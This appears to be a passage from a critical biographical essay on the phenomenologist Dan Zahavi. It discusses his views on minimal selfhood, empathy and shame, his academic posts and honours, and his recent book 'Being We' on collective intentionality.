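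Zahavi's next book on the mind was *The Phenomenological Mind* (2008), an introduction to philosophy of mind and cognitive science that he wrote with the American philosopher Shaun Gallagher. In *Précis*, Gallagher and Zahavi (2008) explain that the chapters take up different topics but all support the claim that phenomenology has something important to contribute. They report that the phenomenologists agreed almost unanimously that self-consciousness is part of all consciousness.

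### Do we notice our own experiences?

Some philosophers deny that we are aware of our experiences. They say experience is transparent, like a clean window. If you try to attend to your experience of a lemon, you end up attending to the lemon. Fred Dretske concluded that everything you are aware of would be the same if you were a zombie, a being without consciousness. On this view, you have no direct way of knowing that you are not one. Zahavi told Marshall that he would consider such a view only as a last resort.

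Zahavi and Kriegel accept part of the idea. They agree that seeing a red apple differs from seeing a yellow sunflower because the objects differ, and they don't think we find the self as a further object next to the apple. But they ask us to compare seeing a lemon with blindsight, in which a person with brain damage picks up information about things without consciously seeing them. The same lemon and the same yellow may be involved in both cases, but they are present *to* someone only in the first. This is good reason to think consciousness involves more than its objects. It is less clear that the extra element is an awareness of the experience, since Dretske could say that conscious information differs in what a person can do with it.

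Other critics grant that we are aware of our experiences but say that these experiences seem to belong to nobody. On this view, "there is a headache" describes the experience correctly, and "I have a headache" adds an owner afterwards. Zahavi replies that experience would then give us no evidence that a headache is ours, and that it would be hard to explain why people can speak with authority about their own headaches.

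He also conceded to Marshall that experiences have no special felt quality of mineness. In *Self and Other* he contrasts mineness with the scent of crushed mint leaves and the taste of chocolate, which are things we experience, whereas mineness is how we experience them and everything else. His critics had some reason to think he believed in such a quality, because the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenological Approaches to Self-Consciousness*, which he wrote with Gallagher, says that all experiences have "a quality of mineness or for-me-ness".

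The concession doesn't satisfy Howell and Thompson (2016). In *Phenomenally Mine*, they argue that for-me-ness must make some difference to what an experience is like and must also refer in some way to the self. Even if a faint hum accompanied all my experiences, it would meet only the first condition, because nothing would make it a sense of *me* rather than, say, a sense of *now*. Howell and Thompson agree that the experiences of the apple and the lemon have something in common, because the same person has them, but this fact about the experiences doesn't show that they feel alike.

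They suggest that reflection produces the sense of ownership. We believe that every experience must be somebody's, so when we think about an experience, we take it to be ours. Before we reflect, they suggest, we have only a looser sense of ourselves, which comes from feeling our bodies, seeing things from one position, and finding that things matter to us or prompt us to act.

In his 2018 reply, Zahavi compares feeling joy with seeing joy in somebody else's face. The two obviously feel different, but they differ in much more than whose joy it is, so the comparison proves less than he needs. To isolate for-me-ness, we would have to compare two experiences that were alike except for their owner, and nobody can have both.

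His other reply is better. Howell and Thompson argue against Kriegel that being aware of something does not make it mine, since I can be aware of a stop sign without its becoming my stop sign. Zahavi asks why reflecting on an experience should then make it mine. They can answer that when I reflect, I also apply beliefs about selves and experiences. But from those beliefs I can conclude only that a headache must be somebody's, and I still need a reason to think it is mine. Howell and Thompson could say, as Schear does, that first-person thought needs no such reason. They would then have to explain why it is still so reliable, which Zahavi can explain by the way the headache is present to me.

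### Is there a self at all?

Many Buddhist philosophers deny that there is a self. Zahavi told Marshall that we should first ask what they are denying. They could be denying that a single self lasts from birth to death, that one subject can hear the first ten seconds of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, or that somebody with a headache can taste coffee at the same time. The last denial is the hardest to believe, because the headache and the taste are present together. Zahavi thinks much of the argument depends on assuming that a self would have to be permanent, and then finding nothing permanent. He adds that even if people construct their identity over a lifetime, it need not be an illusion, since the Second World War was also made up of many parts and was real.

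Some Buddhists reject the self but accept most of what Zahavi says about consciousness. Dignāga and Dharmakīrti, for example, thought that mental states are aware of themselves. The philosopher Miri Albahari has argued that Zahavi's self is so thin that his view comes close to a no-self doctrine. Zahavi concedes that much of the dispute is about words. He keeps the word "self" because he finds it less misleading to say that experience involves a self than to call it impersonal. This is reasonable, but it weakens his claim that a theory of consciousness needs a self, since someone could accept pre-reflective self-consciousness without calling it a self.

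The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger appeals to schizophrenia instead. Some people with the illness say that other people put thoughts into their minds. Howell and Thompson quote a patient who said the thoughts came from "this chap, Chris". Metzinger concludes that a person can have conscious thoughts without experiencing them as their own. Zahavi and Kriegel reply that patients complain because the thoughts turn up in their own minds and not in Chris's. The patients no longer feel that they produce the thoughts, but they are still the ones who experience them.

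Zahavi once suggested that such patients lose the sense of producing their thoughts and attribute them to somebody else, but he now finds this account too simple. In *Self and Other* he also separated two meanings of for-me-ness. One is the familiarity that William James called the "warmth and intimacy" of our own thoughts. Zahavi says illness can disturb or perhaps remove this familiarity, so his view allows for self-disorders. The other is the bare fact that an experience is present to its subject as it is to nobody else, and he thinks this survives in all the cases he discusses. The distinction makes his view more plausible but also hard to test. Anyone who can describe an experience from the inside has had it in this minimal sense, so a patient's report can hardly be evidence against his view.

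Meditation may be a harder case, because a meditator need not report an intruder. *The Functional and Embodied Nature of Pre-reflective Self-consciousness* quotes Metzinger's 2020 claim that the simplest kind of conscious experience lacks even a "minimal phenomenal sense of selfhood". Zahavi could say that a meditator who remembers such a state must have been aware of it, but Metzinger could accept this and still deny that the state involved a self. Zahavi acknowledged to Marshall that philosophers still disagree about whether long-term meditators, expert athletes or people on psychoactive drugs are exceptions.

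### Empathy

In *Self and Other* (2014), Zahavi argues that even if my experiences are present to me as they are to nobody else, it does not follow that I can only guess at yours. He criticises two common accounts of how we understand other people. According to theory-theory, we can't observe mental states, so we infer them from behaviour using a theory of how minds work. According to simulation theory, we imagine ourselves in another person's situation and attribute to them what we would think or feel.

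Zahavi prefers the account of empathy that Husserl shared with his student Edith Stein and with Max Scheler. The German word *Einfühlung* first appeared in 1873, in Robert Vischer's writings on aesthetics. The philosopher Theodor Lipps later used it for our basic capacity to understand others, and the psychologist Edward Titchener translated it as "empathy" in 1909. Lipps thought that we inwardly imitate other people's expressions and project the resulting feelings onto them. Zahavi told Simionescu-Panait that this idea still has followers in philosophy, psychology and neuroscience. Husserl, Stein and Scheler rejected it. They thought we can perceive another person's joy in their face and gestures without having to feel joy ourselves. Empathy in this sense preserves the distinction between the two people, because the empathizer experiences the joy as the other person's.

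Zahavi illustrates this with an example from teaching. On the way to class, he may wonder whether the students will appreciate his interpretation of Wittgenstein's *Tractatus*. To find out, he has to think about what they know or imagine being in their place. After class, a student tells him in tears that her mother has just died. He doubts that he understands her by the same process. Her grief is there in front of him, and he is acquainted with it in a way he could not be if she were absent and he only had beliefs about her.

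The two situations do feel different, and any theory that describes all understanding of others as deliberate inference or imagination is wrong. But a theory-theorist can say that the inference is so fast that we notice only its result, and a simulation theorist can say the same about imitation. Zahavi's example does not rule this out, since we are also unaware of most of what the brain does when we see a chair. The example does support the claim that, in our experience, we sometimes see grief in a face without having to work out that it is there. He could see that the student was sad without being told, but he learned why only when she told him that her mother had died.

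Zahavi thinks that perception comes first in understanding others and that inference and imagination build on it. He does not claim that perception is enough for everything we want to know about them. The evidence from infants fits the view that perception comes first, but it leaves open how much adults still rely on perception when they deal with people they cannot see.

### Shame

In the last part of *Self and Other*, Zahavi examines how other people affect our awareness of ourselves. He chose shame as his example because it concerns the whole person. Someone who is ashamed feels, perhaps wrongly, that a flaw shows who they are. Shame also seems to require an audience, even though people can feel it when they are alone, for example when they come across an unkind letter they wrote years ago.

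Zahavi agrees that we can feel shame when alone but thinks that this comes later. We first feel ashamed when we notice other people's contempt or disapproval. Then we learn to look at ourselves as they did, and can feel ashamed without them. Shame is thus a form of self-consciousness that we acquire through other people, and it belongs to the richer, socially formed self. It also requires the minimal self, since we must be subjects to feel exposed to someone else's gaze.

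This account explains why shame makes people want to hide, which would be odd if shame were only a private judgment about oneself. Zahavi's claim about the order of the two kinds of shame is harder to establish. A child who minds failing at something may be applying a standard by which nobody has ever judged them, and philosophical analysis cannot establish whether that feeling is already shame or only disappointment. Psychologists would have to find out whether children show shame at their own failures before experiencing anyone's disapproval.

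## Which posts and honours has he held, and what has he worked on since 2018?

In November 2018 Zahavi gave a talk at St Hilda's College, Oxford, where he had recently become a senior research fellow. Oxford Talks' *Professor Dan Zahavi* lists its title as "Shame as a Self-Other-Conscious Emotion". Over the next few years he focused less on pairs of people and more on groups, asking what it takes to think, feel or act together as a "we".

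### Posts and editorial work

Zahavi became professor of philosophy at Oxford in September 2018 and held the post until 2021. It was part-time, according to the Center for Subjectivity Research's *Dan Zahavi joins University of Oxford* (2018), and he kept his chair in Copenhagen and continued to direct the center. He also supervised or co-supervised an Oxford doctoral student, Raphaël Millière.

As of late 2026 he is professor of philosophy in the University of Copenhagen's Department of Communication and still runs the center. He teaches mostly master's students, and his courses have covered shame, collective intentionality and Husserl's late work *Crisis*, according to the university. By 2018 he had supervised or co-supervised 18 completed doctoral theses, on subjects including Husserl's concept of the I, cerebral palsy and expert musicianship. One of those students, Mads Gram Henriksen,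 wrote about schizophrenia and in 2026 became professor of clinical and theoretical phenomenology in collaboration with Region Zealand, a Danish regional authority.

From 2007 to 2025 Zahavi was co-editor-in-chief of *Phenomenology and the Cognitive Sciences*, after six years on its editorial board. He edited *The Oxford Handbook of Contemporary Phenomenology* (2012) and a companion volume on the history of the tradition (2018). He has been on the editorial board of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy since 2007.

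### Honours

Zahavi won most of his prizes between 2000 and 2013. His book *Self-Awareness and Alterity* won the Edward Goodwin Ballard Book Prize in Phenomenology in 2000, and the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters gave him a silver medal the same year. In 2006 he received the Elite Research Prize from the Danish Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation. The University of Copenhagen describes the prize as Denmark's largest public research award, for young researchers of international standing who have contributed greatly to Danish research.

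The Academy elected Zahavi a member in 2007. In 2011 it awarded him the Carlsberg Foundation's Research Prize, which marked 200 years since the birth of the foundation's creator, the brewer J.C. Jacobsen. In 2013 he won the humanities and social sciences research prize of Dansk Magisterforening, a Danish union for academics. The Queen of Denmark made him a Knight of the Order of the Dannebrog in 2017, an honour for service to the country.

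The Institut International de Philosophie elected Zahavi a member in 2001, and the Nordic Society for Phenomenology made him honorary president in 2014. He had founded the society and been its president until 2007.

Since 2019 his honours have mostly been appointments and invitations. The Center for Subjectivity Research's *News* (2026) lists a five-year honorary professorship at the University of Southern Denmark from 2020, a visiting professorship at the Chinese University of Hong Kong announced in 2023, and the 2024 Veroni Memorial Lecture at Kent State University in Ohio. In 2022 the center also announced an eight-volume Chinese edition of his collected works and a book about him by Pablo Emanuel Garcia.

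### "Who are we?"

Philosophers use the term "collective intentionality" for thinking, feeling or acting together as a "we". Zahavi gives a wide range of examples. He might share his teammates' joy after a match, or tell his mother that "we" have finished moving her furniture. He might also regret that "we, the Danes" lost Scania to the Swedes in 1658, long before he was born.

He was already working on the topic before he went to Oxford. In May 2017 he won 4.4 million kroner for a project called "You and We". According to the Center for Subjectivity Research's *New Grant* (2017), he wanted to find out whether people need an I–thou relation, in which two people relate to each other as "you", to experience themselves or act as members of a group.

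"Who are we?" followed in 2020 and was much larger. The European Research Council gave it €2.4 million, and the Carlsberg Foundation gave it 14,575,940 kroner, according to the foundation's *Who are we?* (2019). Together the grants came to about 33 million kroner over five years, nearly as much as the Danish National Research Foundation (DNRF) had given the whole center over its first ten. The Council chose 222 projects from 2,052 applications, about one in nine, according to the DNRF's *Three out of six new Danish recipients of an ERC Advanced Grant*.

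Zahavi gave a political reason for the research in the Center for Subjectivity Research's *Major EU grant for research on collective identity*, citing the rise of nationalism and identity politics and the growing emphasis on "us" and "them". But he and six other researchers planned to work mainly on theory. They would collaborate with psychologists, sociologists and anthropologists, and return to interwar philosophers who had discussed shared emotion and community. These included Husserl, Scheler, Stein and less familiar figures such as Gerda Walther, who wrote about the ontology of social communities, or what kind of thing a community is.

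According to *A new, systematic theory for the concept of 'we'*, the EU's CORDIS record of the grant, the project's working hypothesis was that nobody can explain the we without also explaining the self and how people understand one another. This let Zahavi bring his earlier work on both topics into the debate about groups. The main result was his book *Being We*, which Oxford University Press published in January 2025. One of its central questions is whether individual subjectivity needs a communal grounding, or whether a we always presupposes already existing selves.

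### Does the community come first?

Zahavi had argued in an essay for The Philosopher, while he was still at Oxford, that a "we" presupposes selves. His opponents hold that the community comes first, but they mean different things by this. Some say that children experience themselves as part of a family or tribe before they develop a perspective of their own. Others say that a self must be able to think of itself as "I", which people learn from other speakers. The most radical view is that people would have no experiences at all without a community.

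A good argument for putting the community first is that who we are depends partly on what we care about, and we learned to care about most of it from other people. Zahavi accepts this, and he considers it a fantasy that people spring from the earth like mushrooms and join others only when it suits them, as Thomas Hobbes supposed. But he denies that people are simply what their groups make them, because then all members of a group would be alike in every essential respect.

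This objection works only against a crude version of the view. Hardly any two people belong to exactly the same groups, so someone who traces identity to a combination of memberships can explain many of the differences between individuals. They can also add that people respond differently to the same upbringing. Zahavi therefore needs a reason to think that some part of the self does not come from the community.

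Zahavi thinks people are subjects because they have a minimal self. According to some developmental psychologists, infants can already tell their own bodies from their surroundings. Severe dementia can destroy the values and commitments that a person acquired from others, but Zahavi thinks the minimal self lasts as long as experience does. He can therefore agree that people learn the word "I" from others and still deny that this is how they become subjects.

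Anyone who rejects this has to hold that experience itself comes from social life, as the German psychologist Wolfgang Prinz does. He claims that people who grew up without any social contact would be like zombies, "completely self-less and thus without consciousness". Some developmental psychologists have suggested that an infant's feelings are unconscious at first and become conscious when its caretaker teaches it to attend to them. Zahavi replies that this is just another higher-order theory and fails for the same reason as the rest.

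That reply depends on his case against higher-order theories, which their defenders have ways of answering. He also complains that nobody has explained how social interaction could give rise to experience. Nobody has fully explained how brain activity does so either, and few people conclude that it doesn't. But we have plenty of evidence that experience depends on the brain, and Prinz would need comparable evidence that it depends on social interaction. Many animals grow up without parental care, and it would be strange to conclude that they feel nothing.

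Zahavi's other main argument is that a we consists of distinct people who each experience themselves as "one of us". When *Being We* came out, he told the University of Copenhagen (2025) that objective markers such as social class or blood type, which people can have without knowing it, are not much help in understanding what it means to be part of a we. Belonging need not be a choice, since people grow up in families and nations they never picked, but it does require a first-person perspective. A we is also plural, so its members must differ from one another. Zahavi concludes that it makes no sense to derive individuals from an original group in which nobody was distinct yet.

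This is convincing if the original group is meant to be a kind of fusion. He had made much the same point about Husserl when he warned against an "undifferentiated collectivity". But his opponents don't have to believe in fusion. They could hold that a newborn becomes a self by joining its parents, who are already distinct individuals and say "we" to each other. That community would come before the child, but not before all individuals.

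Zahavi replies that an infant's first experiences may happen in company without depending on it. He adds that being among people is not the same as being part of a "we", since people also compete with, use or ignore one another. So even if babies are social from birth, it does not follow that they start out as members of a "we". His opponents therefore need more than the fact that nobody grows up alone, but these replies don't show that they are wrong. For that, he still relies on the minimal self.

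Zahavi argues that if people can share emotions and even identities, a self cannot be a sealed, disembodied inner space. He also argues that anyone who denies the self has to deny the community as well, because there is no "we" without an "I". I doubt this would trouble many Buddhists, since someone who regards persons as useful fictions can say the same about communities and still use both words in everyday life.

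### From "you" to "we"

Zahavi argues that to belong to a group, a person must feel part of it and the other members must recognise that person as one of them. A guitarist may think of himself as part of a band, for example, while the other members see him as hired help. On Zahavi's view, a theory of the "we" therefore has to cover how its members relate to one another.

Zahavi doubts that just any relation between people is enough to form a we. Suppose you and I are strangers in a waiting room, quietly studying each other. Each of us knows that the other has thoughts and plans, but treats the other as someone to observe. If you then speak to me, I become aware of you as someone who is aware of me, and I experience myself as the person you are talking to. Zahavi calls this second-person engagement and suggests that it is crucial for a we. Earlier philosophers held similar views. Martin Buber,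 best known for *I and Thou*, thought that only people who can truly say "thou" to one another can truly say "we". The Austrian philosopher Alfred Schutz held that a we-relationship arises when two people each turn to the other as a "thou".

Zahavi's suggestion fits friends and couples well, but addressing each other is not enough to make even two people a "we". Opponents in a bitter quarrel address each other constantly, and each is painfully aware of how the other sees them, yet they may share nothing that either would call "we". A "we" also requires something else, perhaps a common aim or a feeling that both regard as theirs.

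Large groups are harder to explain, since a Dane who regrets the loss of Scania has never met most other Danes. Zahavi recognises the difference and says that shared rituals, traditions and expectations unite such groups. He could still argue that nobody can join a "we" of strangers without first having been a "you" to somebody. This would resemble the role of the first encounter with another person in his reading of Husserl. But psychologists would have to test this claim about how people acquire the capacity to say "we", and it would not explain why a person feels part of one nation and not another. In the essay, Zahavi presents the role of the "you" as a proposal that needs more work on reciprocity, recognition and communication.

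### Reception and other recent work

Joachim's (2026) review *Being We*, which shares its title with the book it reviews, begins with two friends at dinner. One comes back to the table and says, "We just bombed a school." The other replies that the country no longer represents them, and the two argue. The scene is a good test for Zahavi's account because "we" here means a nation, and one of its citizens is trying to withdraw from it. If being part of a we requires experiencing oneself as one of its members, a person who sincerely stops doing so has left, even if they still pay taxes and vote. Yet they may be ashamed of the bombing in a way that a foreigner would not be. Zahavi could say that this shame shows they still identify with the country, whatever they claim. That seems right in many cases, but it means that people can be wrong about which groups they identify with, so we can't always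 settle the matter by asking them.

The review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* was favourable. The Center for Subjectivity Research's *New review of Prof. Dan Zahavi’s book Being We* (2026) highlights the review's praise for how successfully the book shows that phenomenology is relevant to social ontology, the study of what groups and other social things are. Zahavi directs the center, so it naturally picked out praise. Showing that phenomenology is relevant is also a more modest achievement than correctly settling whether the self or the community comes first.

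Zahavi has also discussed the book outside academic journals. On the philosophy podcast Overthink's *Episode 146* (2025), he and the hosts talked about how communicating through screens has changed what it means to be together. He had lectured on online communication in 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic. On MANA's *EP #6 Phenomena, No-Self & Empathy w. Professor Dan Zahavi* (May 2026), he talked about empathy, Buddhist ideas of no-self, and panpsychism, the view that consciousness is found throughout nature.

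He has also kept up his older interests. He and Gallagher published an extensively revised third edition of *The Phenomenological Mind* in 2020, and a new edition of his introduction *Phenomenology: The Basics* followed in 2025. In September 2025 he also published *Det skrøbelige selv* ("The Fragile Self"), a Danish-language study of the schizophrenia spectrum, with Josef Parnas, Maja Zandersen and Lennart Jansson. Parnas and Jansson had interviewed their first patients at Hvidovre more than twenty years earlier.
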